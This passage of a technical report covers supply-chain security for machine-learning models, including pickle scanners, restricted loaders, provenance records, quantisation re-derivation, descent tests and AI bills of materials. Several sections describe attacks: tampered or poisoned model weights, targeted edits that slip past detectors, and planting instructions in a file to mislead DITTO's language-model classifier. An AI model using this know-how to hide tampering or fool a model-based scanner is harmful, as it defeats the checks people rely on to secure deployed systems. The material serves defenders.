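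Model scanners mostly don't cover custom code that runs when a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues ran four security tools, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and none reported anything in the functions that run during loading. The tools mainly inspect saved model files, so this result doesn't show that the functions are harmless. Ordinary code checkers read Python, but they look for poor practice more than for malicious code. One such checker, Bandit, found problems in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and 78% of its findings were a common debugging statement that is usually low-risk.

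A company that needs such a model has to review the code as it would any other outside software, and should then keep a copy of the exact version it reviewed. If the servers fetch the code from the hub each time they start, the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, could change the code after the review.

### Converting to a data-only format

The most thorough defence against a malicious pickle is to extract the weights, save them as safetensors and delete the pickle. The converter doesn't need to detect malicious instructions, because the safetensors format has no place for instructions.

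Converting the pickle still requires opening it, which is the dangerous step. The conversion should run on an isolated machine with no network access and no passwords or other sensitive data, preferably with a restricted loader. After that, the production servers never need the original file.

Hugging Face offers a tool that converts PyTorch models and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model. Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these proposals and found that most owners ignored them. Some developers who switched reported loading errors or worse results from the converted model, so a company should test the converted file before relying on it.

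Conversion also fails when a model needs something that isn't a number, such as a custom Python object. It doesn't protect anyone who still loads the old file. Kellas and colleagues note that owners often leave the pickle beside the safetensors version for compatibility. A company that copies the whole repository may copy both, and an old script may then load the pickle. Deleting the pickle from the company's own registry removes that risk.

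As with a quantised copy, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted file.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader opens a pickle but lets it use only functions on an approved list, called an allowlist. PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Its allowlist covers the functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few simple containers. If a file tries to import any other function, loading stops with an error before that function can run.

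The main practical problem with PyTorch's restricted loader is that it blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the loader wouldn't open. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the functions it blocked came from ordinary libraries, such as the numerical library NumPy.

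Users can add functions to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid this work by switching the protection off. Flair, a text-processing library, does this in its own loading function, so users can lose the protection without choosing to.

PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each library. Before loading a model, it analyses the library's source code to find which classes the model should contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. The resulting policy has a list of what the file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For the embedding library sentence-transformers, the policy permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls.

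Python programs can add new kinds of data to an object while they run, so this analysis sometimes leaves out something a model needs. PickleBall therefore replaces an unlisted import with an inert placeholder instead of stopping, and raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. A leftover record of training settings, for example, may never be used when the model answers questions.

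In tests on 16 libraries, PickleBall loaded 201 of 252 harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 files in the malicious set. PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 of the harmless models. Most of the harmless models PickleBall blocked belonged to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models whose files refer to the same classes by inconsistent names. PickleBall typically added less than 2% to the time spent reading the pickle. To build the policies, the team had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis could process them.

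An allowlist can also let an attack through if the attacker combines permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on either loader. The loader itself can also have bugs. Ubuntu's security notice *CVE-2026-24747* (January 2026) reports that in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code even with the restricted loader switched on. A company that relies on this defence has to keep PyTorch up to date, and isolating the loading process is still worthwhile.

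### Scanners

A scanner inspects a file without loading it and reports anything suspicious. Unlike a restricted loader, it doesn't stop the file from running afterwards. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which compares the functions a pickle imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous.

Both approaches judge a function by its name, which leads to missed attacks and false alarms. A denylist misses harmful functions that nobody has thought to add. The same function can also be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach a forbidden function, but it is also used to rebuild YOLO models when they are loaded. Scanners that flag every use of `getattr` therefore raise false alarms on these popular models.

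A scanner may also fail to read a file the way the loader does. Models come in many kinds of archive, and a scanner that doesn't unpack one of them will miss its contents. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) explains that two programs can interpret the same pickle file differently because the format has no official specification. A scan that ends in an error should count as no result, not a clean one.

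Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran several tools on PickleBall's collection. Their results and those of Kellas and colleagues allow a comparison of scanners and loaders on the same files:

| Defence | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 | Files in the malicious set missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 95 | 0 |
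| PickleBall | 51 | 0 |

The two loaders refused all 84 files labelled malicious, but they also refused far more harmless models than the two scanners did. Ali and Case found that one of those 84 files contains no attack, and Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusion. The scanners were therefore right to pass that file, and the loaders were wrongly credited for refusing it. Another 23 files ran without doing anything harmful when Ali and Case opened them, and 16 of those only printed a message. These files demonstrate that a model file can run code, so the set is a weaker test of how the tools would handle a careful attacker.

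Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model while monitoring what its process does to the operating system. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models. It initially detected only 47 of the 84 malicious files, largely because it reports harmful actions and many of the files took none. This method can catch an attack whose function names look harmless, but a payload that waits for a later condition may not run during the test.

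### Judging how a function is used

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, is designed to solve the `getattr` problem by examining what a file does with each function. It uses the normal framework to find the pickle inside the archive, then steps through the instructions without executing the risky ones. It records which function the file would call, with what arguments, and what would happen to the result. It then removes routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or attacking the machine.

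Qin and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. On it, DITTO missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, about seven per run. A scan took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with about 0.2 for the older scanners.

PickleScan did much worse in the same study. It wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about a quarter, and 28.7% of the harmless files it could read in the full benchmark. The 706 were files without a valid Hugging Face scan result, plus 21 harmless ones that Hugging Face had already labelled unsafe, so they weren't a random sample of the hub. The full benchmark added PickleBall's models, and the percentages imply roughly 95 false alarms among them, but Ali and Case counted 16. The two teams probably disagreed about which of PickleScan's warnings count as an alert. A company that adopts a scanner also has to decide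 which warnings count, and that decision may affect the number of alarms more than the choice of scanner does.

DITTO's result also depends heavily on its language model. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them obvious demonstrations. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. In 7 of the 20 false alarms they examined, the default model's explanation described harmless behaviour, but its verdict was still that the file was malicious.

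DITTO also has a weakness that older scanners don't. Its language model reads text from the file, so an attacker could include instructions meant to make it classify the file as safe. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but one test is too few to show that it reliably resists them. Its results would be more convincing if another team reproduced them on files that Qin and colleagues hadn't collected.

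### Why most alerts are false

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, about 1 in 2,560. Suppose a scanner with DITTO's reported error rates checked the same models:

```
malicious models                     41
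harmless models                      105,000 - 41   = 104,959

correct alerts (none missed)         41
false alerts (0.7% of harmless)      0.007 x 104,959 = about 735

share of alerts that are correct     41 / (41 + 735) = about 5%
```

About 19 of every 20 alerts would be false. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, there would be around 26,000 false alerts, and only one alert in 640 would be correct. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 malicious models as real-world malware, so a given alert is even less likely to point to a serious attack.

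The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because the 105,000 models include formats that can't contain pickle data, while the error rates come from tests on pickle files. If only a tenth of the models contained pickle data, and all 41 malicious ones were among them, the better scanner would raise about 73 false alerts and 36% of its alerts would be correct. For a scanner with a 25% false-alarm rate, under 2% of alerts would still be correct.

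Hugging Face's own labels show the same problem. Of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result in Qin and colleagues' survey, the hub had marked 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. The hub had labelled another 2,998 "caution", about a third of the total and far more than most users would investigate.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because ModelScan and PickleScan are free to download and an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes. With ModelScan's error rates from the table, a clean scan would lower the chance that a randomly chosen upload is malicious from 1 in 2,560 to about 1 in 22,000, but only if attackers don't prepare for the scanner.

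For the support assistant, a rule about file formats avoids most of this guesswork. The company can accept only GGUF and safetensors files, refuse models that need custom code, and have someone review the chat template as code. If the embedding model is available only as a pickle, the company can convert it once on an isolated machine and test the result. It would then need to scan only the files awaiting conversion, when a person has time to investigate an alert.

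## Provenance: how a model was made and whether that can be checked

Inspection can show that a model file contains no code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers it does contain. To judge those numbers, a company needs to know which base model, training data, program and settings produced them. A record of these is the model's provenance, which a digest or signature does not provide.

Provenance records are also useful after release. If researchers find a fault in a popular base model, a company can use its records to look up which of its models were derived from that model. If it kept only digests and signatures, it has to ask every supplier and trust the answers.

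### The fields of a provenance statement

SLSA's widely used provenance format is an in-toto statement, the same kind of signed statement that OMS puts inside a model signature. An OMS statement mainly lists files, while SLSA provenance also describes the run that produced them.

Suppose the company decided to fine-tune the 14 GB model, meaning to train it further, on 5,000 past customer conversations. The provenance of that run could look like this, with invented values and with plain names where real statements use web addresses:

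```
subject
  support-ft.safetensors          sha256  9d1e...
buildDefinition
  buildType                       fine-tuning job, version 1
  externalParameters
    training script               train.py
    passes over the data          3
    learning rate                 0.00002
    random seed                   17
  internalParameters
    machine                       8 GPUs
  resolvedDependencies
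    base model                    sha256  b83f...
    conversations.jsonl           sha256  40c7...
    training code                 commit  e15a...
    container image               sha256  77d2...
runDetails
  builder                         company training platform
  startedOn                       2026-09-14 20:05
  finishedOn                      2026-09-15 03:40
```

In a provenance statement, the subject is the output and the resolved dependencies are the inputs. The builder is the platform that ran the job and attests to the rest of the statement. External parameters are the settings that came from whoever started the job, and internal parameters are those the platform set.

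A verifier compares the provenance record with what the company expects. The subject's digest must match the file's, the signature must come from a platform the company trusts, and the script must be the approved one. The verifier can also compare the base model's digest with the one its maker signed. If they match, the fine-tuned file has a documented link to the signed original.

The list of inputs is the weakest part of the statement, because SLSA requires complete external parameters at its highest build level but only a best effort at listing resolved dependencies. The statement might therefore omit a dataset that a training script downloads partway through the run. The company can prevent this by cutting the training machine off from the network and supplying only the listed files.

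Each statement covers one step, but a model usually goes through several, so in-toto also lets a pipeline's owner specify which steps must happen, in what order, and who may carry out each one. A verifier with that policy can reject a model whose chain of statements has a gap, for example a quantised file with no record of the fine-tuning before it.

### What the SLSA levels grade

SLSA's build levels grade how hard the provenance record is to forge or tamper with. At level 1 a provenance statement exists, but it may be incomplete or unsigned. At level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the statement, so a developer can't simply write one on a laptop. At level 3 the platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from user-supplied code.

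The levels don't measure the model's quality. A fine-tuning run on mislabelled conversations could reach level 3 as easily as a good one, and the record would accurately list the digest of the mislabelled data. The levels also don't require that anyone else be able to repeat the run.

### Where training fits badly

Ordinary software has source code small enough for an auditor to read, and recompiling it takes little computing power. With effort, the second build can match the first byte for byte. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a large open-source operating system, where more than 96% of the packages in one release were identical in continuous rebuild tests.

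Training data plays much the same role for a model as source code does for ordinary software, but it is often too large, private or legally sensitive to publish. A digest in the provenance statement commits the producer to one dataset, so the producer can't name a different one later without being noticed. Outsiders can't learn anything about the data's contents from the digest, though, and the statement is still accurate if some of the documents are poisoned.

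Training runs also rarely repeat exactly. Computers round after nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, and 2,049 rounds back down:

```
(2048 + 1) + 1   =   2048 + 1   =   2048
2048 + (1 + 1)   =   2048 + 2   =   2050
```

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run, which can change the rounding. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences spread through the weights. Two runs that faithfully follow the same provenance statement will typically produce models that behave alike but have different digests. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but a different type of GPU may still round differently. Repeating the training of a large base model also costs as much as the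 original run, which few third parties would pay for.

### Who stands behind the evidence

The easiest evidence to provide is a claim by the producer, such as a line on the download page naming the base model. According to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and the accuracy of their stated ancestry depends almost entirely on the uploaders' honesty.

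A statement from the build system is stronger because the producer no longer writes its own record. The verifier instead has to trust the platform's operator, or the processor's manufacturer if the processor signs the statement. Re-derivation is stronger still, because a third party repeats the step from the recorded inputs and checks that the output has the same digest, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of what the producer did.

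| Evidence | What it would take to pass off a false record | What the producer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's claim | A false sentence | A sentence |
| Statement signed by the build platform | Control of the platform or its key | Runs on a platform that verifiers trust |
| Statement signed by trusted hardware | A flaw in the processor or in the approved program | Runs on processors that support it |
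| Re-derivation | A broken hash function, or dishonest rebuilders | Every input, and a process that gives the same bytes each time |

For training, hardware signatures are usually the strongest evidence within reach. Quantisation is cheap enough to repeat, so re-derivation is a realistic goal there.

### Atlas

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor isolates a program so that even the machine's operator can't easily read or alter its data. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software inside. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses TEEs to record how a model was made when a company trains it on rented machines and doesn't fully trust the provider.

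1. A client program on the provider's machines computes the digest of every input and asks a verification service whether it matches a known good value.
2. The training code runs inside a TEE, and the client records its settings and operations.
3. When the job ends, the client computes the digests of the outputs and signs the whole record with a key that the TEE generated.
4. The record includes the digest of the earlier record for each input, which creates a chain from the finished model back to the data.
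5. The client submits the record to a transparency log, which the prototype built on Sigstore's.

A verifier checks the signatures and digests, then the TEE's evidence about the software, and finally the chain of earlier records, as far back as the verifier's policy requires. The training data can stay private because only its digest has to be in the log.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype on fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Recording added less than 8% to training time. They called these tests preliminary and left detailed benchmarks for later, so the figure is a rough guide at best. It is also weak evidence of the overhead for a 7-billion-parameter model, where nearly all the arithmetic runs on GPUs. Atlas secured data transfer between the main processor and the GPU, but in early 2025 hardware support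 for attesting GPU computation was still limited.

The design also does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. This exclusion matters more than usual because Atlas is meant to guard against dishonesty by the provider, which owns the machines.

### An individual draft at the IETF

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain that extends to the model's answers. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit a draft, and no IETF group has adopted this one. The first version, dated March 31, 2026, expired on October 2 under the IETF's six-month limit, but Liu and Tsai cite a second version from late August.

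The chain in the first version has five signed records, for the training data, the weights, an optional quantisation, the deployment and each answer. Each record after the first contains the digest of the previous one. The sample deployment record includes evidence from an NVIDIA GPU running in a confidential mode, which would partly fill the gap left by Atlas.

The producer hashes each training document, arranges the digests in a Merkle tree and signs the final digest. It can later prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing that document and a short series of digests, without revealing the other documents. It cannot use the tree to prove to an author that a book was left out, because the tree can only show that a document is present. The record also has fields for whether all the data was licensed and how many documents a poisoning check flagged, but these are only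 the producer's signed claims.

The quantisation record comes closest to what the support assistant needs. It contains the digests of the source weights and the quantised file, the name and digest of the quantisation program, and the rounding error in each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting files with unusually large errors. The draft cites an attack demonstrated by Egashira and colleagues as one of its motivations, but this check wouldn't stop that attack, because the quantisation is done correctly and the errors would look normal.

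The draft's instructions for verifying a full chain also omit a step for quantisation. They go straight from the deployment record to the record for the full-precision weights, so a company verifying a quantised model would have to add the step itself.

### Repeating a quantisation

Liu and Tsai asked how many popular quantised models an outsider could re-derive. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that had no GGUF weights, and picked one file from each of the other 198. For each file, they checked whether the source weights were available, whether anyone had recorded the version of the quantisation program, whether the calibration file was available if there was one, and whether there was any record of the build environment (the compiler, processor type and related settings behind the quantisation program).

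None of the 198 repositories passed. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for at most 148 of them. This is an upper bound because a fine-tuned model counted if its original base model was public. Only 111 met a stricter rule requiring a full-precision file in the repository itself. Publishers named the release of llama.cpp, the open-source program that usually does the quantising, on 19 model cards (the models' description pages), but no publisher fully described the build.

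The figure is zero partly because the GGUF file format has no standard field for the build environment. The files may still be reproducible. To test how close the published information comes to being enough, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from bartowski, an unusually open publisher who provides the full-precision file and the calibration file and names the llama.cpp release. They tried to recreate a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository, using both an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers, and an arm64 processor, the type in recent Apple computers.

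| Files | Reproduced from the model card's information | With the missing details, on x86 | With the missing details, on arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 4-bit files | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Four 8-bit files | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All eight | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The first of two missing details was the recipe. The usual label for a 4-bit file, "Q4_K_M", doesn't fully describe it, because publishers give some parts of a model more bits than the standard preset does. In the three newer models, between 75 and 100 arrays of weights had a different precision from the preset. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the 23 quantised versions on offer from the label alone, but reproduced all of them once they had the recipe.

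The recipe came from the header of the published file. This does little to weaken the check, because the recipe only assigns a number format to each array of weights. If quantising the untampered source model in those formats gives exactly the published weights, the quantiser can't have made any other change to them.

The second missing detail was a compiler setting. Quantisation groups weights into blocks that share a scaling factor, and the program searches for the factor with the smallest rounding error. The search repeatedly calculates a × b + c. Some builds do this with one combined instruction that rounds once, while others use two instructions and round twice. The results can differ in the last digit, and when two scaling factors are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the program selects and therefore which weights are stored in the file.

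The default arm64 build used the combined instruction and the x86 build didn't. When Liu and Tsai switched it off, both processors produced identical 4-bit files for the three newer models. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching it off changed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to switch the instruction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

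The one file that failed on x86 came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose compiled instructions depend on the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and none matched more than 170 of the file's 339 arrays. On arm64, two 8-bit files also failed, but the differences were harmless. In blocks where every weight is zero, the two processors store different bytes that decode to the same zeros.

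"Reproduced" here means all the weights matched. A whole-file digest would often still differ, because the quantisation program writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's disk into the header. A promotion gate would need a digest of the weights alone, or a program that removes such details first, and then a separate check of the tokenizer and chat template. The results also come from a publisher who discloses far more than most.

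### Why the calibration file has to be kept

Many publishers quantise models using a calibration file called an importance matrix, or imatrix. To make it, they run the full-precision model on sample text and record how strongly the text activates different parts of the model. They then use this record to decide which rounding errors to avoid. The sample text is often public, but recording which text the publisher used may not be enough.

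Liu and Tsai tested this with the smallest of the four models. They downloaded the exact text linked from its model card and recomputed the calibration file with the stated release. The new file had the same structure and the same word counts, but none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was about 1 part in 18,000. When they quantised the model with the new file and kept every other setting the same, 141 of its 335 arrays changed.

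A publisher therefore has to keep the calibration file, make it available and record its digest. The digest shows which file the publisher used, but not that the file was a sensible or honest choice. A publisher who picked strange calibration text to make the model worse at a particular task would still pass re-derivation.

### Linking the copy to the signed original

Valid signatures on a 14 GB model and on a 3.5 GB file said to be its quantised copy don't prove that the copy was made from the model. To check that, someone has to quantise the model again and compare the result with the copy.

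That comparison requires a single correct file, but without a fixed environment there may be several. In a trial with a fifth repository, Liu and Tsai made four honest copies on two processors and got three different files, none of which matched the published one. A verifier with those results can't tell whether the publisher tampered with the file or just used a different compiler.

Their remedy is for the quantiser to sign a manifest of everything that went into the file: the recipe, the build environment, the tokenizer, the chat template, and the digests of the source weights and calibration file. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantisation and publish signed results in a transparency log, so most users would only have to look them up. SLSA's format already has room for this information. The calibration file could go under resolved dependencies and the compiler setting under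 the parameters, but no rule requires publishers to include these details.

The chain can extend back to the maker's release. Before quantising, a publisher converts the maker's files to a full-precision GGUF. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for one model and got the same bytes. One model is weak evidence, but conversion is simpler than quantising and involves less rounding that could go wrong.

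The company could also avoid the question by verifying the signed original and quantising it in-house. It would then know every input, and no third party would have handled the weights after they were signed. Quantising a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't need special hardware. The company would still have to test the quantised file, because the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated works no matter who does the quantising.

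### Why a near match isn't enough

If honest copies differ slightly, a verifier might accept near matches, and Liu and Tsai measured how much room that would leave for an attacker. In one comparison of two honest 4-bit copies, 0.22% of the weights differed, usually by very little. Changing a stored 4-bit value by one step typically moved the weight about 20 times further than that, so a detector could look for large changes.

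Some pairs of build environments differ much more than others, so a verifier who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to allow for the largest difference. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about two million randomly placed edits could fall within that tolerance.

A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. The model has a row of numbers for each word it can output, and Liu and Tsai made small changes to one such row. Asked to complete "the opposite of hot is", the altered model answered "hot", and all three of their detection methods missed the edit. Similar changes failed to alter the answer to "two plus two equals". But a check that misses some targeted edits can't certify a file, and the limits on rounding error in Sharif's draft have the same weakness. An exact comparison detects even a single changed weight.

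### Spot checks

A verifier could try to save work by re-deriving only a random sample of the file. Suppose the file has N units, such as blocks of weights, and an attacker has altered m of them. One randomly chosen check misses all the altered units with probability 1 - m/N. If each of k checks picks a unit at random from the whole file, the chance that at least one of them finds an alteration is

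```
P = 1 - (1 - m/N)^k
```

With 10 altered units among 10,000:

```
one check misses          1 - 10/10,000  =  0.999
k checks all miss         0.999^k
for 95% detection         0.999^k = 0.05
                          k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999)  =  about 3,000
```

The formula allows a verifier to check the same unit more than once. Without repeats, the verifier needs about 2,590 checks, which is still a quarter of the file.

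Spot checks work well only when an attacker has changed a lot. If only one block is different, the verifier has to check 95% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding it. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 of its roughly 27 million blocks altered, Liu and Tsai calculated that around 810,000 checks, or 3% of the blocks, would give the same chance. But the verifier also has to confirm that the source weights for those blocks are genuine, which means downloading the whole 14 GB source file if the maker signed a single digest for it. Repeating the entire quantisation then takes little extra work.

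### Testing whether one model descends from another

Often the company has no provenance record, or has reason to doubt the one it has. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so comparing two models' weights can reveal shared ancestry. *modelDNA* recounts that in September 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough, until members of the public compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

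Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It relies on the fact that shuffling the units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. Two models that started from separate random weights should therefore match no better in their actual order than after a shuffle. A model and its fine-tuned copy should match far better in their actual order, because fine-tuning leaves each unit in place.

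In the simplest version, the tester shuffles one model 99 times and measures how similar each shuffled version is to the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar of the 100 versions. This probability is called a p-value, and the tester can use it to set the rate of false alarms in advance. Zhu and colleagues also developed faster versions of the test that can produce much smaller p-values.

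They tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs. The tests clearly identified all 69 related pairs, including one whose descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even with no misses in 69 pairs, the true miss rate could be around 4%, and it could be higher because many of the pairs share a model. To check for false alarms in a hard case, they also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. The tests correctly classified them as independent.

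Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat the exact tests by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that realigns the units before comparing them. It gave near-zero values for related pairs, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and its values for 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as expected. The evidence for its false-alarm rate comes only from experiments, without the mathematical guarantee of the exact tests.

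Rounding has altered every weight in the support assistant's file, which complicates tracing its origin. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, included quantised (rounded) descendants in their tests on small networks and on GPT-2, an early language model. Their score ranked every true descendant above every unrelated model. On ten public versions of LLaMA-2, a larger model, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. The results are encouraging, but ten models are too few to estimate an error rate. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) attempts a finer distinction between models that share a base, models from the same series and models with nothing in common.

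### Testing a model through its answers

These methods need the weights, which a company doesn't have if its supplier offers the model only as an online service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the models' outputs instead. They sent the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counted how often both chose the same next token. They also compared the suspect with control models known not to be its parents. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they classed the two as related.

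With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships in two collections totalling more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. On the larger and more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of real relationships found from 56% to 77%. However, the share of reported relationships that were real fell from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

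These figures are for the harder task of finding a parent in a list of candidates. When Nikolić and colleagues named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all the positive results were correct. The support assistant fits this case because the quantiser claims a specific original. However, the choice of controls matters a great deal. With only four random controls on the varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. The study also didn't cover people who know about the test and alter their model to evade it.

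*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a different test, suited to a model's original developer. Language models retain stronger traces of examples from late in training than of earlier ones. Since developers shuffle the examples at random, only a model derived from the developer's should show traces that follow the order of that training run. The developer can look for this pattern in the suspect model's answers or in text it has already produced. An outside company usually can't, because it doesn't know the order.

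Wrongly claiming that one model derives from another can do more damage than missing a real link, particularly in a licence dispute. The tool described in *modelDNA* therefore uses cautious thresholds and gives no verdict in unclear cases. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, so a company could screen many models cheaply.

For the support assistant, a test of descent could show that the 3.5 GB file comes from a different model than the quantiser claims. It couldn't reveal a backdoor, because a tampered copy also descends from the original. The PoisonGPT model would probably have passed, since the researchers made it by altering a genuine model.

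## Software and AI bills of materials

A provenance statement or a test of descent covers one artefact, but the support assistant has two models, dozens of software libraries, an index and an agent configuration. If attackers take over one of those libraries, the company has to find out quickly whether and where it uses that library. It can do this by searching a bill of materials, which is a list of the system's components.

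*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with 17 partner agencies, describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, or list of ingredients. The inventory is nested because it records which components are part of other components.

An AI-BOM (also called an SBOM for AI or ML-BOM) adds models, datasets and other AI components to the software inventory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that any AI-BOM must include a full SBOM or come with one.

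An AI-BOM is easy to confuse with other documents about a model. For the assistant's 3.5 GB model file, they would hold different information:

| Document | What it records about the file |
|---|---|
| Signature | The quantiser's key approved a file with this digest |
| Provenance statement | This program made the file from these inputs, with these settings |
| Model card | The model's intended uses, test scores and known weaknesses, mostly in prose |
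| AI-BOM | Release 14 of the support assistant contains this file, along with these other components |

Provenance statements and BOMs both list inputs, but a provenance statement covers one run, while a BOM covers a whole product, whose parts may come from hundreds of runs at different organisations. Publishers write model cards for people to read, so an AI-BOM usually just links to the card.

Someone could also edit or swap the BOM file, so it needs its own signature, although a signed BOM can still be wrong.

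### An AI-BOM for the support assistant

Suppose the company put release 14 of the assistant into production in March 2026. A short AI-BOM for it could look like this. The values are invented, except for the version and digest of LiteLLM, a real Python library that connects programs to language models:

```
BOM
  author               the company's platform team
  version              1
  timestamp            2026-03-23 16:40 UTC
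  tool                 BOM generator, version 3.2
  generation context   after build

COMPONENT             VERSION      PRODUCER       LICENCE       SHA-256
support-assistant     14           the company    proprietary   (see parts)
serving image         14           the company    mixed         3c90...
agent framework       2.4.1        a third party  MIT           d7e2...
litellm               1.82.3       BerriAI        MIT           6099...
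support model         4-bit GGUF   the quantiser  Apache-2.0    a41f...
base model            1.0          model maker    custom        b83f...
embedding model       1.5          a third party  Apache-2.0    5e07...
product index         2026-03-23   the company    proprietary   90bd...
agent configuration   14           the company    proprietary   1f6b...
training data         unknown      model maker    withheld      withheld

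RELATIONS
support-assistant     includes       serving image, support model,
                                     embedding model, product index,
                                     agent configuration
serving image         includes       agent framework
agent framework       depends on     litellm
support model         derived from   base model
base model            trained on     training data
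```

The author is whoever compiled the list, and the producer is whoever made the component. They are often different, as with the support model here.

"After build" means the tool examined the finished container image. A tool run before the build would have read the agent framework's requirements, which might specify only "litellm, 1.80 or newer". It couldn't have identified which version the build would fetch.

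Each component would also have a machine-readable identifier, which this short version leaves out. LiteLLM's would be the package URL `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.3`, where "pypi" refers to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. Searching by name alone is unreliable because people abbreviate names and two publishers can use the same one.

The list includes the base model and the training data, although neither is part of the product, because the support model is derived from them and a fault in either could have carried over. The company probably copied the "derived from" line from the quantiser's download page, and repeating it in a BOM doesn't make it more reliable.

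### CycloneDX and SPDX

Companies mostly exchange BOMs in one of two machine-readable formats. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added fields for machine learning in version 1.5, released in 2023, and SPDX added them in version 3.0, released in 2024.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with an optional model card inside the entry | An "AIPackage", with fields for the type of model, training, metrics and limitations |
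| A dataset | A component of the type "data", with fields for contents, sensitivity and the people responsible | A "DatasetPackage", with fields for size, collection, preprocessing and known bias |
| Trained on | A list of datasets inside the model card | A "trainedOn" relationship between the two entries, with a separate "testedOn" |
| Derived from | A list of ancestors in the model's "pedigree" | A "descendantOf" relationship between the two entries |

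Both formats can express everything in the example, and they differ mainly in where a program has to look for it. To find every model trained on a particular dataset, a program can search an SPDX file's relationships directly, whereas in CycloneDX it has to open each model's card. But CycloneDX keeps most information about a model in one place, which is convenient for anyone reading a single entry.

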